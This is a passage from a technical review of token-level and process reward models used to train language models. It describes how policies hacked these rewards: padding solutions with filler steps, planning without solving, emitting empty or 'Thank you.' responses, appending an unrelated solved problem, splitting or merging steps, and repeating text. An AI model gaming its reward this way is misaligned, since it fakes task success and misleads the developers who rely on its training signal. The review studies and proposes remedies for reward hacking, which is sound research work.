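Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence marker lost the most probability, and it lost more when the constraint was weaker. Models trained with a weaker constraint also wrote longer responses, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that DPO had learned a preference for length. This preference about the whole response had become concentrated in one token, so token rewards computed from such a model would tend to penalise a policy for ending its answer.

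These extremes were hard to detect from ranking accuracy. When β fell from 0.01 to 0.005, the Mistral model's score on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 16.3% to 12.4%, but the share of held-out pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly rose from 75.1% to 76.6%. A second model, Tulu 2, produced degenerate text at β = 0.005, yet its implicit reward still ranked 75.0% of pairs correctly.

### Do the scores pick out the right tokens?

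A more direct test compares token scores with known errors. ProcessBench provides math solutions in which annotators have marked the first wrong step. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at passing correct ones (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). Accuracies of 60% and 30% give a score of 40, and a model that flags an error in every solution scores zero.

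Gao and colleagues ran the test on reward models built from four base models. Q-RM is an explicit token-level model. The other three use log-ratios, and only IPVRM trains on partial solutions.

| Base model | Q-RM | DPO | Right-or-wrong labels | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.2 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.7 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |
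| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |

Q-RM clearly beat the DPO reward on two base models and beat it by less on the largest, but it didn't beat it on Llama-3.2-1B. IPVRM did at least as well as Q-RM everywhere, so the log-ratio itself doesn't prevent a model from locating errors. What the model learns to predict seems to matter more. With Qwen3-0.6B, giving early partial solutions more weight raised IPVRM's F1 score from 39.1 to 40.1 but made it worse at choosing among complete solutions. Giving late ones more weight had the opposite effects.

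In Nikulkov's results on the same benchmark, the DPO reward scored 43.2 and TCRM 44.9 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while splitting a score among tokens by attention weight, as ABC does, scored only 24.7. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. Some of that lead comes from the model's larger size, but token scores inferred from outcomes evidently miss many errors that a model can learn to find from step labels.

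*Se-DPO* argues that misplaced rewards, such as those on line breaks, reflect an early stage of training and not a limit of the implicit reward. Its reason is that DPO's ranking of tokens settles only gradually. But the ranking could also settle on a wrong order, so the argument needs a comparison of the ranking with labelled errors.

Researchers can also plant the errors themselves, as Rafailov and colleagues did in a single summary. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a related test. It compares the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when the prompt describes a user, for instance as a morning person, and when the description is empty. When a word that conflicted with the description was replaced with one that agreed with it, the difference was concentrated on the relevant words. The log-ratio can therefore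 be precise, but here it came from a change of prompt that was relevant to only a few words, whereas in preference training the model has to learn which words matter.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Its critic gives a reading for every token but learns only from a reward for the whole response, and it works with a type of language model that refines a complete text over several steps. When the researchers corrupted one token in a correct solution, the readings responded to the position of the change. The paper cautions that this doesn't show that the critic assigns credit according to meaning. It also notes that one wrong token in the answer can be enough to make a solution fail, while success depends on more than one correct token. Training on outcomes may therefore teach a model more about where a response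 went wrong than about which tokens made it good.

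## How do policies exploit rewards for tokens and steps?

A policy can exploit different errors in a reward model depending on how the training algorithm combines the model's scores. Most experiments on this question use mathematical reasoning, where a process reward model scores each step of a solution, typically by estimating the probability that the step is correct.

### Sum, average and minimum

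Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, with the error in the third. The table compares it with other responses to the same problem. The steps of the correct solution score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Each filler step, such as "Let us check this again", scores 0.8. When the policy writes the flawed solution as one long step, that step scores 0.7 because the reward model partly misses the error.

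| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solution | 2.6 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Flawed solution with ten filler steps | 10.6 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Flawed solution as one long step | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| First step only | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Correct solution | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.8 |

Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up, so every filler step earns another 0.8, and the padded solution scores three times as much as the correct one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a few high-scoring steps can also make up for wrong ones.

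Averaging limits the gain from filler, which can pull the average towards 0.8 but never past it. Filler therefore helps the flawed solution and hurts the correct one. However, the policy can also raise the average by merging its steps into one that the reward model judges less accurately.

When a solution's reward is the minimum of its step scores, filler has no effect unless it scores below the worst step. But because the lowest score sets the whole reward, one misjudged step can give a correct solution a low reward. Each added step is also another chance of a low score. The minimum and the average therefore both rank the first step alone above the complete correct solution, unless a separate reward for the final answer outweighs the difference.

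### Filler steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on both correct answers and step scores. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned a score between 0 and 1. Seven filler steps scored at 0.8 each would total 5.6 points, more than a correct answer.

The step labels may have led the reward model to score filler highly. A language model wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. A needless step passes this test as long as the solution can still succeed, so the reward model did not learn from these labels to penalise filler.

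The policy learned to write more and more short steps. In a response about a number sequence, it wrote headings such as "Understand pattern" (which scored 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), and later an emoji (0.20) and "Step nothing" (0.13). The response earned 146 points in total, so it must have had more than 140 steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward model can't recognise meaningless repetition as poor. In this example it did give the last steps low scores, but because the scores are summed, any step that scores above zero still increases the total reward.

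They tested two remedies. Clip replaces a step's score r with

min( r − η, 0 )

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.7, the flawed solution's scores become 0, 0, −0.4 and −0.2. Filler at 0.8 earns nothing, and "Step nothing" costs 0.57. Since no step can earn a positive reward, Clip on its own favours short responses, and the reward for a correct answer has to counteract this.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step gets zero. The flawed solution's rewards become 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. All the other scores cancel. The rewards from any step before the last onwards likewise add up to that step's own score, so the policy gradient multiplies each of its tokens by

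(score of the token's own step) + (reward for a correct answer)

and later filler can't raise this number. The cancellation resembles potential-based shaping, but Delta isn't an instance of it, because a step's reward depends on the step after it and the total still varies with the first step's score.

Delta removes the incentive to write many steps, but a policy can still gain by writing safe ones. If a filler step scores 0.8 and a useful but difficult step scores 0.5, the filler gets more credit unless the difficult step raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 6 percentage points.

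The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH, first when the model always picks its most probable token and then when it samples. Normalisation here means the usual rescaling of the step scores.

| Reward | Most probable token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
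| With normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Raw step scores ruined the policy within one epoch, and normalising them only delayed the collapse. Gao and colleagues also tested two other common remedies, a penalty for each step and division by the number of steps. They padded a correct solution with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step or copies of the last sentence. With enough copies of the last sentence, both remedies gave the padded version a higher reward than the original.

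Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. The combined method scored 0.9 points higher than rewarding correct answers alone, which is about one standard error on MATH's 5,000 test problems. Across six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points with greedy decoding. With sampling, the combined method scored higher for every model, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

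In the more recent *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policies also reached near-perfect process scores without gains in accuracy. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still lists reinforcement learning with process reward models as an open problem because of reward hacking.

### Rewarding the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself. Their method, PURE, maximises the score of a response's worst step. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get zero. To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE first transforms the scores,

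r\*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ / T)

and then adds them up as usual. Lower scores get larger weights, and as T approaches zero only the worst step keeps its score. At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the flawed solution's total falls from 2.6 to 0.33, and ten filler steps at 0.8 raise it only to 0.35.

One response from training shows how the credit differs. It had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Before a baseline was subtracted, summation gave the first planning step an advantage of +2.54 and all six solution steps negative advantages. Training on these advantages would make the policy plan more and solve less. Under the minimum, every advantage was negative, and the first wrong step had the largest, at −0.32.

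Taking the minimum also discards information. It penalizes correct steps for a later error, and a policy that corrects its mistake gains almost nothing because the worst score stays the same.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human labels for individual steps and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 problems. In the combined runs, a program also checked the final answers to a tenth of these problems. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

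| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Worst step only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Worst step and 10% checked answers | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as the run rewarded for correct answers to reach the same accuracy on a 500-problem sample of MATH. When the step scores were summed instead of taking their minimum, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the policies scored about 30%, well below the starting model.

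The accuracy figures come from the best checkpoint saved in each run, so they don't reflect any later collapse. The combined reward's 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is almost entirely due to one benchmark, AMC 2023, where the policy solved nine more of the 40 questions.

### Three exploits and a collapse

Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking. In one, a policy trained under summation planned solutions without carrying them out. Asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, for example, it listed seven steps of identities to apply but never calculated anything.

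Another policy wrote its whole solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines that separate steps. It did this because the baseline subtracted the other responses' average step score at every step. A response with more steps therefore had more deductions, even if its worst step was equally good. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps removed the bias.

The most common exploit was to give a useless response, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or no text at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a step can't reflect that nothing follows. In the main run, using the minimum step score delayed this exploit until training step 270, but it still appeared in every experiment that used step scores alone. Adding checks on a tenth of the answers kept the main combined run stable.

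Checking answers did not prevent every collapse, however. In a run with doubled step rewards, the policy began at step 361 to write long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Four steps later, accuracy collapsed. Cheng and colleagues marked such responses as wrong, but this helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

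A rerun of PURE's code casts further doubt on the remedy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* repeated the experiments with three random seeds and a new process reward model, trained on human step labels but built on a different, 14-billion-parameter language model. All three policies hacked this reward model, with or without checked answers for 10% of the data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 training steps. The policies ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which still scored about 0.65. Adding checked answers made the smallest policy collapse sooner. The rerun used twice PURE's learning rate for the runs on step scores alone, which may have hastened their collapse, but it used the same rate as PURE for the runs that also used checked answers.

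The same paper trained a reward model without step labels, using a language model's judgements of which steps were correct. Both Math policies completed training on its scores without signs of hacking, and averaged 1.7 and 4.1 points higher on three benchmarks than policies trained on correct answers. But Qwen2.5-7B learned to hack it after about 100 training steps by writing one correct opening step and stopping. For the equation |2n − 7| = 3, it split the problem into two cases, solved neither and scored 0.99. Taking the minimum of the step scores allows this, as the "first step only" row of the earlier table shows.

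To find out why the two reward models failed differently, the researchers trained a third with the ordinary supervised procedure, using labels from the second. The policy no longer gave empty responses, but it wrote full solutions as one long step. The researchers infer that the type of hacking depends mainly on the labels and less on the training procedure.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that process reward models may be easy to hack because they are trained on too few step-level labels. In the rerun, however, the model trained on human labels failed sooner and more severely than the model trained without them, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

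### Appended problems, split steps and merged steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a reward model that writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under four reward formulas, and the exploits changed with the formula.

The simplest reward formula gives 1 if the final verdict is positive and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to follow a failed attempt with an unrelated problem that it could solve. After a wrong answer about walking speeds, for instance, it multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the reward model gave the whole response the maximum reward. The training reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell close to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by withholding the reward unless the response contained exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. Training with a reward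 model that gave only a final verdict also collapsed, after about 400 training steps, so the exploit does not depend on step-level verdicts.

The next formula adds the share of correct steps:

0.4 · k / n + 0.6 · y

where the reward model accepts k of the n steps, and y is the final verdict. If 8 of 10 steps are correct, splitting each correct step in two raises the share from 0.80 to 16/18, or 0.89. The reward rises by only 0.036. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within a group, so when every response to a problem gets the same verdict, small differences in the share determine the entire advantage. At training step 80, the policy solved one problem in 19 steps. At step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer. This formula led to the lowest accuracy of the four.

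A third formula does not penalize correct steps in failed solutions or reward wrong steps in successful ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions again grew longer. The reward model found few errors in long solutions, so long failed solutions received little of the penalty for failing. This formula still gave the best accuracy on three benchmarks, 44.0% compared with 41.1% for a reward based on the final verdict alone.

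The last formula gives each correct step in an n-step solution +1/n and each wrong step −1/n, and it led the policy to put its whole solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns 1, whereas each correct step in a longer solution earns only a fraction of that. But a flawless solution earns a total of 1 whatever its length, so dividing by n can't be the whole explanation.

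The rest comes from the baseline, which averages over all the steps in a group. For example, a group might contain two flawless solutions, one with ten steps and one with a single step. Each of the ten steps gets a reward of 0.1 and the single step gets 1, so the mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.26. After normalisation, each of the ten steps gets −0.32 and the single step gets +3.16. The algorithm then adds up the values from each step onwards, so the first step of the ten-step solution has a step-level advantage of −3.16. PURE's step-level baseline had the same fault.

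Combining the reward model's final verdict with a format check, which gives every token the same credit, worked well. When the reward model explained its verdicts, the policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on correct answers.

### Do preference-trained token rewards have the same weaknesses?

When rewards are summed over tokens or steps, a policy can raise its total reward by adding filler if ordinary text earns a positive reward. Process reward models output probabilities, so ordinary steps do earn a positive reward. Token scores learned from preferences have no fixed zero point, so ordinary text may or may not score above zero. Yin and colleagues set a zero point by normalising the scores, but a filler phrase still raises the total if it scores above the average for its position.

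Methods whose token rewards add up to the response-level score are better protected against filler. With attention weights, score differences or Shapley values, filler raises the total only if it raises the score of the whole response. The same is true of the credits in Nikulkov's model. Its predicted score fell when a prompt asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response went on to an eleventh.

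This protection depends on the response-level score, which may itself favour length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO in RLHF doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a version of Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's method, which rescales the rewards, kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. On-policy distillation, which uses no reward model, can also lead to long, repetitive responses.

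A policy can split or merge units only if it can influence their boundaries. It has little influence over token boundaries, which the tokeniser sets, but more over those of sentences and phrases. For instance, it could turn several sentences into one by replacing full stops with "and". The exploits in mathematics are therefore more relevant to segment-level rewards than to token-level ones.

Direct evidence from human-feedback data is limited, but repetition is the exploit with the most support outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques and rewarding it for similarity to human critiques. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised unnecessary points worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating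 identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then changed the instructions for measuring similarity to check for repetition first. Yin and colleagues' token-level model also rewarded repeated text.

### Matching remedies to exploits

Penalties for repetition, like rewards, can apply to individual tokens. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a policy with a length-dependent reward repeated phrases to lengthen its reasoning on hard problems. Penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than penalizing the whole response, presumably because it identified where the repetition occurred. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses the reward model to flag circular reasoning and deducts 0.3 if the response also misses the correct answer.

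Updating the reward model during training, as PRIME does, addresses the scoring errors themselves but needs a steady supply of checked answers. The table lists remedies that leave the reward model unchanged.

| Reward formula | Behaviour it rewards | Remedy | Cost or weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | Filler, or planning without solving | Clip | Needs a threshold, and no step can earn a positive reward |
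| Sum of step scores | Filler, or planning without solving | Delta | Still favours safe steps over difficult ones |
| Sum of step scores | Filler, or planning without solving | Minimum | One misjudged step decides the reward, and corrections earn almost nothing |
| Minimum of step scores | Empty responses, or one safe opening step | Check some final answers | Needs known answers, and failed in the rerun of PURE |
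| Share of correct steps | Splitting steps | Use only the final verdict | Gives up step-level credit |
| Step scores minus an average per step | Merging all steps into one | Spread the baseline over tokens | Does not prevent empty responses |
| Final verdict on the whole response | Appending a problem already solved | Require one marked answer and nothing after it | Works only if answers have a fixed format |
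| Reward that increases with length | Repeating phrases | Penalise the repeated tokens | Can miss repetition in different words |

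## Is a fine-grained reward hacked more than a single score?

Policies can also hack a reward that scores only the whole response. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) include response length, markdown formatting, certain word sequences and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit in standard RLHF. Whether finer rewards reduce or worsen this hacking depends largely on whether they change a response's total reward or only divide that total across the response.

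### More errors to exploit, or one blunt signal?

One view is that each additional score may add an error the policy can exploit. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and for each token the reference model gives equal probability to two equally good options. The reward model's score for each option has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy that always takes the higher-scoring option gains about 5.6 points from errors alone. If the reward model scored only the complete response, finding the same response by random sampling would take about 10³⁰ attempts, which is the number of possible responses.

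The response is the same in both cases, and a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of 100 × log 2, or about 69, from the reference model. In this example, finer scores make the errors much easier to find, but they don't change the maximum a policy can gain from those errors at a given KL divergence.

*S2T-RLHF* argues the opposite. With a single final reward and value estimates close to zero, nearly all the tokens in a response have advantages of the same sign. If a response scores well because it contains an emoji, training makes everything else in it more likely too. *S2T-RLHF* infers that a few patterns that strongly affect the reward model can dominate the updates, which raises the risk of overoptimisation.

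When the value function is poor, a single score does push every token in a response in the same direction. But tokens that don't affect the score appear in both good and bad responses, so the updates to them cancel on average. The shared direction therefore adds noise without creating a lasting preference for the wrong features.

Precise credit can help a policy find a flaw in the reward. Suppose an emoji adds 1 to a response's score, while other differences between responses have a standard deviation of 2. If 8 of 16 responses contain the emoji, the difference between the average scores with and without it has a standard error of 1, so the emoji's effect is hard to distinguish from noise. A token-level reward that puts the extra point on the emoji shows this effect in the first response that contains the emoji.

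### Does the total reward change?

Potential-based shaping does not change how responses rank by total reward, so the best policy has the same flaws as before. If the reward model overrates emojis, a policy trained to the optimum will overuse them with or without shaping. Shaping can change only the path and speed of training, as in RTO's shaping ablation.

Training speed still matters because developers stop training long before the optimum. If a denser reward makes each update more effective, the same number of updates moves the policy further, possibly past the point where true quality peaks. A developer who switched to such a reward and kept the old stopping point could see more hacking even though the reward model was no worse. Which reward is faster depends on whether training is measured in updates or generated tokens. Singh and colleagues tested a Monte-Carlo reward that was ahead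 of GRPO per update but behind it per generated token.

Attention weights and Shapley values keep the total reward unchanged, but PPO can still favour one continuation over another that is equally good or better. In Singh and colleagues' high-weight runs, even credits that averaged zero within each response lowered accuracy.

When a finer reward changes the total, it can encourage new behaviour, as summed step scores encouraged filler steps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that process reward models score longer steps higher even when the logic is the same. It also describes policies that learn to write convincing steps with no bearing on the final answer. A checker that scores only the final answer has neither weakness, but it can't detect bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

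In *ACE-SQL* (2026), partial credit did worse than all-or-nothing credit. One part of its system selects the database columns needed to answer a question. Rewarding only exactly correct sets improved selection by 2.7 points, while rewarding partly correct sets improved it by 0.8 points and left the full system 1.5 points below its starting level. The paper suggests that the policy exploited the partial credit by choosing plausible but incomplete sets. It also suggests that the more frequent reward may have dominated the training of the rest of the system. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that partial credit for tests passed made no significant difference to reward hacking in a coding environment with a known loophole.

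Changing the total can also improve it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single score can, in principle, rank responses perfectly for a given task. Hacking requires errors in the score and an optimiser that makes rare errors common. If a whole-response model fails to penalise a false sentence because the tone is confident, scoring each sentence accurately removes that error. The number of scores therefore matters less than whether the new total ranks responses better than the old one.

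### Curves of learned and true reward

Comparing how badly two rewards are hacked requires tracking true quality throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced the standard method in 2022. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of those labels, and PPO trained policies against these models. Plotting the learned and gold rewards against the policy's distance from its starting point shows where the gold reward starts to fall while the learned reward keeps rising.

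With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and falls back to zero at a divergence of 55. In the experiments, larger reward models and more preference data led to higher gold rewards. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

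The curves measure optimisation by KL divergence, which makes them unreliable for comparing training methods. The same study tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so the study warns against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Lambert also notes that the divergence varies with the training method. Token-level rewards could likewise change how much divergence each improvement requires.

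Plotting the gold reward against the learned reward made the two methods look more alike. Such a plot can compare token-level and response-level rewards only if their totals share a scale. Otherwise, researchers would have to score both policies with the same response-level model.

DPO-type methods produce similar curves, although they train no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, and measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to the dataset's. As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, it peaked in most runs within the first quarter of a single pass through the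 data.

The 1-billion-parameter models overoptimised almost immediately, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models were less prone to it. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, overoptimised less than the other losses. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, so the models were exploiting more than length.

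These results matter for token-level rewards because RTO takes its rewards from a DPO model. If that model is already past its peak, its errors carry over into RTO's token rewards. Checking the DPO model's ranking accuracy may not reveal the problem, since Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the same model's win rate.

### How much can the preference data support?

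The 2022 study didn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. A September 2026 paper by Aouad and colleagues derives one. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

At first, the divergence K limits the gains, so moving further from the reference model helps. Once K exceeds about log M, the preference data can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks making the policy worse. Adding data helps only slowly because of the logarithm. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

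Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With the smallest model and clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0% and √M explained 80.3%. This is clear evidence for slow growth, but it barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train policies. They name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

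Their upper limit applies however the developer turns the comparisons into a reward, so within their model, splitting the reward among tokens can't raise it. Splitting adds no information about which responses people prefer, although labels on individual errors do add information.

But the proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent. Real responses share words and claims, so learning that one sentence is false gives information about the reward of every other response that contains it. Token-level reward models are meant to exploit this overlap, which the theory leaves out.

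### What S2T-RLHF does and what it tested

*S2T-RLHF* tries to make dense rewards safer by limiting how unevenly they are distributed. It first estimates how much each sentence affects the reward model's score for the response by making up to three variants of the sentence, each with one word deleted, and recording how that score and the sentence's internal representation change. A regression turns these changes into an influence vector for the sentence. A rule based on Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, then sets each sentence's share of the score. Finally, a small network divides that share among the sentence's tokens.

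A sentence that made a good response worse can get as much positive credit as one that made it better, because the shares don't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. If the influence vectors are at right angles to one another, the bargaining rule makes each share proportional to the length of the sentence's vector, which is the same whether deleting words raised or lowered the score.

In the actual training code, the shares scale the response's advantage A. Token t gets

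Aₜ = A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip( wₜ / w̄ ) ]

where wₜ is the token's share, w̄ is the average share, λ sets how much the shares matter, and clip keeps the ratio within fixed limits. Suppose A is −2 and λ is 0.5. A sentence of five tokens has a share of 0.6, a sentence of 15 tokens has 0.4, and each splits its share evenly. If clipping doesn't intervene, each token in the short sentence gets −3.40 and each token in the long one gets −1.53. The average is still −2.

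Since the shares are never negative, every token keeps the sign of the whole response's advantage. The paper attributes overoptimisation to this shared sign, but the method changes only how strongly each token is reinforced or discouraged, within limits. The paper also acknowledges that dividing a score can't correct a reward model that prefers bad responses.

In the experiments, Gemma-2-9B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue preferences with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The full method was compared with standard RLHF and with versions that used only the sentence shares or only the token shares. The table shows averages over three seeds. The last column gives the variance of the reward model's scores within a batch of responses.

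| Version | KL divergence, steps 0–1,000 | KL divergence, steps 5,000–6,000 | Score variance, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.0041 | 0.0052 | 0.24 |
| Sentence shares only | 0.0037 | 0.0062 | 0.40 |
| Token shares only | 0.0046 | 0.0090 | 0.43 |
| Sentence and token shares | 0.0042 | 0.0084 | 0.45 |

Late in training, all three divided rewards had moved the policy further than standard RLHF, and the two versions with token shares had moved it furthest. Score variance, which the paper lists as a measure of instability, was lowest under standard RLHF, although the reported spreads are about as large as the values. The steadier training objective described earlier is only part of the evidence on stability, and the other measures give mixed results.

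The full method also reached the highest learned reward, followed by token shares, sentence shares and standard RLHF. Early to midway through training, sentence shares earned more reward than token shares at a smaller divergence. Better training could explain these results, but so could overoptimisation, which would also produce a higher learned reward at a greater divergence.

The token-only version moved away from the reference model fastest in stress tests of the first 500 updates at three higher learning rates. Standard RLHF and sentence shares generally stayed closest. A fourth test used a KL constraint of 0.1, which the paper calls stricter. But the default KL coefficient is 0.15, so if both numbers refer to the same setting, the penalty was weaker.

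In a further run at more than three times the default learning rate, attention-based redistribution and SCAR both collapsed. Their policies kept moving away from the reference model while the learned reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. The full method did not collapse. The paper attributes the collapse to very fine-grained credit amplifying noise. This is only one run, and the collapse isn't overoptimisation, because a policy that was hacking the reward model would have kept the learned reward high.

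A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters provides the closest thing to a gold score. It scored the full method's final answers above those of standard RLHF in 51.1% of comparisons and below them in 39.5%, but the split against SCAR was only 45.8% to 44.1%. On prompts from two toxicity datasets, attention-based redistribution beat the full method. The separate reward model belongs to the same family as the one used in training and may share its biases. All methods were given the same number of updates, but each training step took 21 seconds with the full method and 12 with standard RLHF.

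### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to plot curves of learned and true reward for token-level, segment-level and response-level rewards trained on the same data. S2T-RLHF comes closest, tracking the divergence and the learned reward for four versions on one dataset, but it uses the second reward model to score only the finished policies. That test can't show whether a policy was still improving or had already peaked and declined.

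Yin and colleagues trained rewards at all three levels on the same preferences, but compared the policies by benchmark scores at the end of training. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots the learned reward against the divergence for PPO and for a method that learns a value for every token. The differences between the two curves are mostly noise, and the paper has no gold reward to check for overoptimisation.
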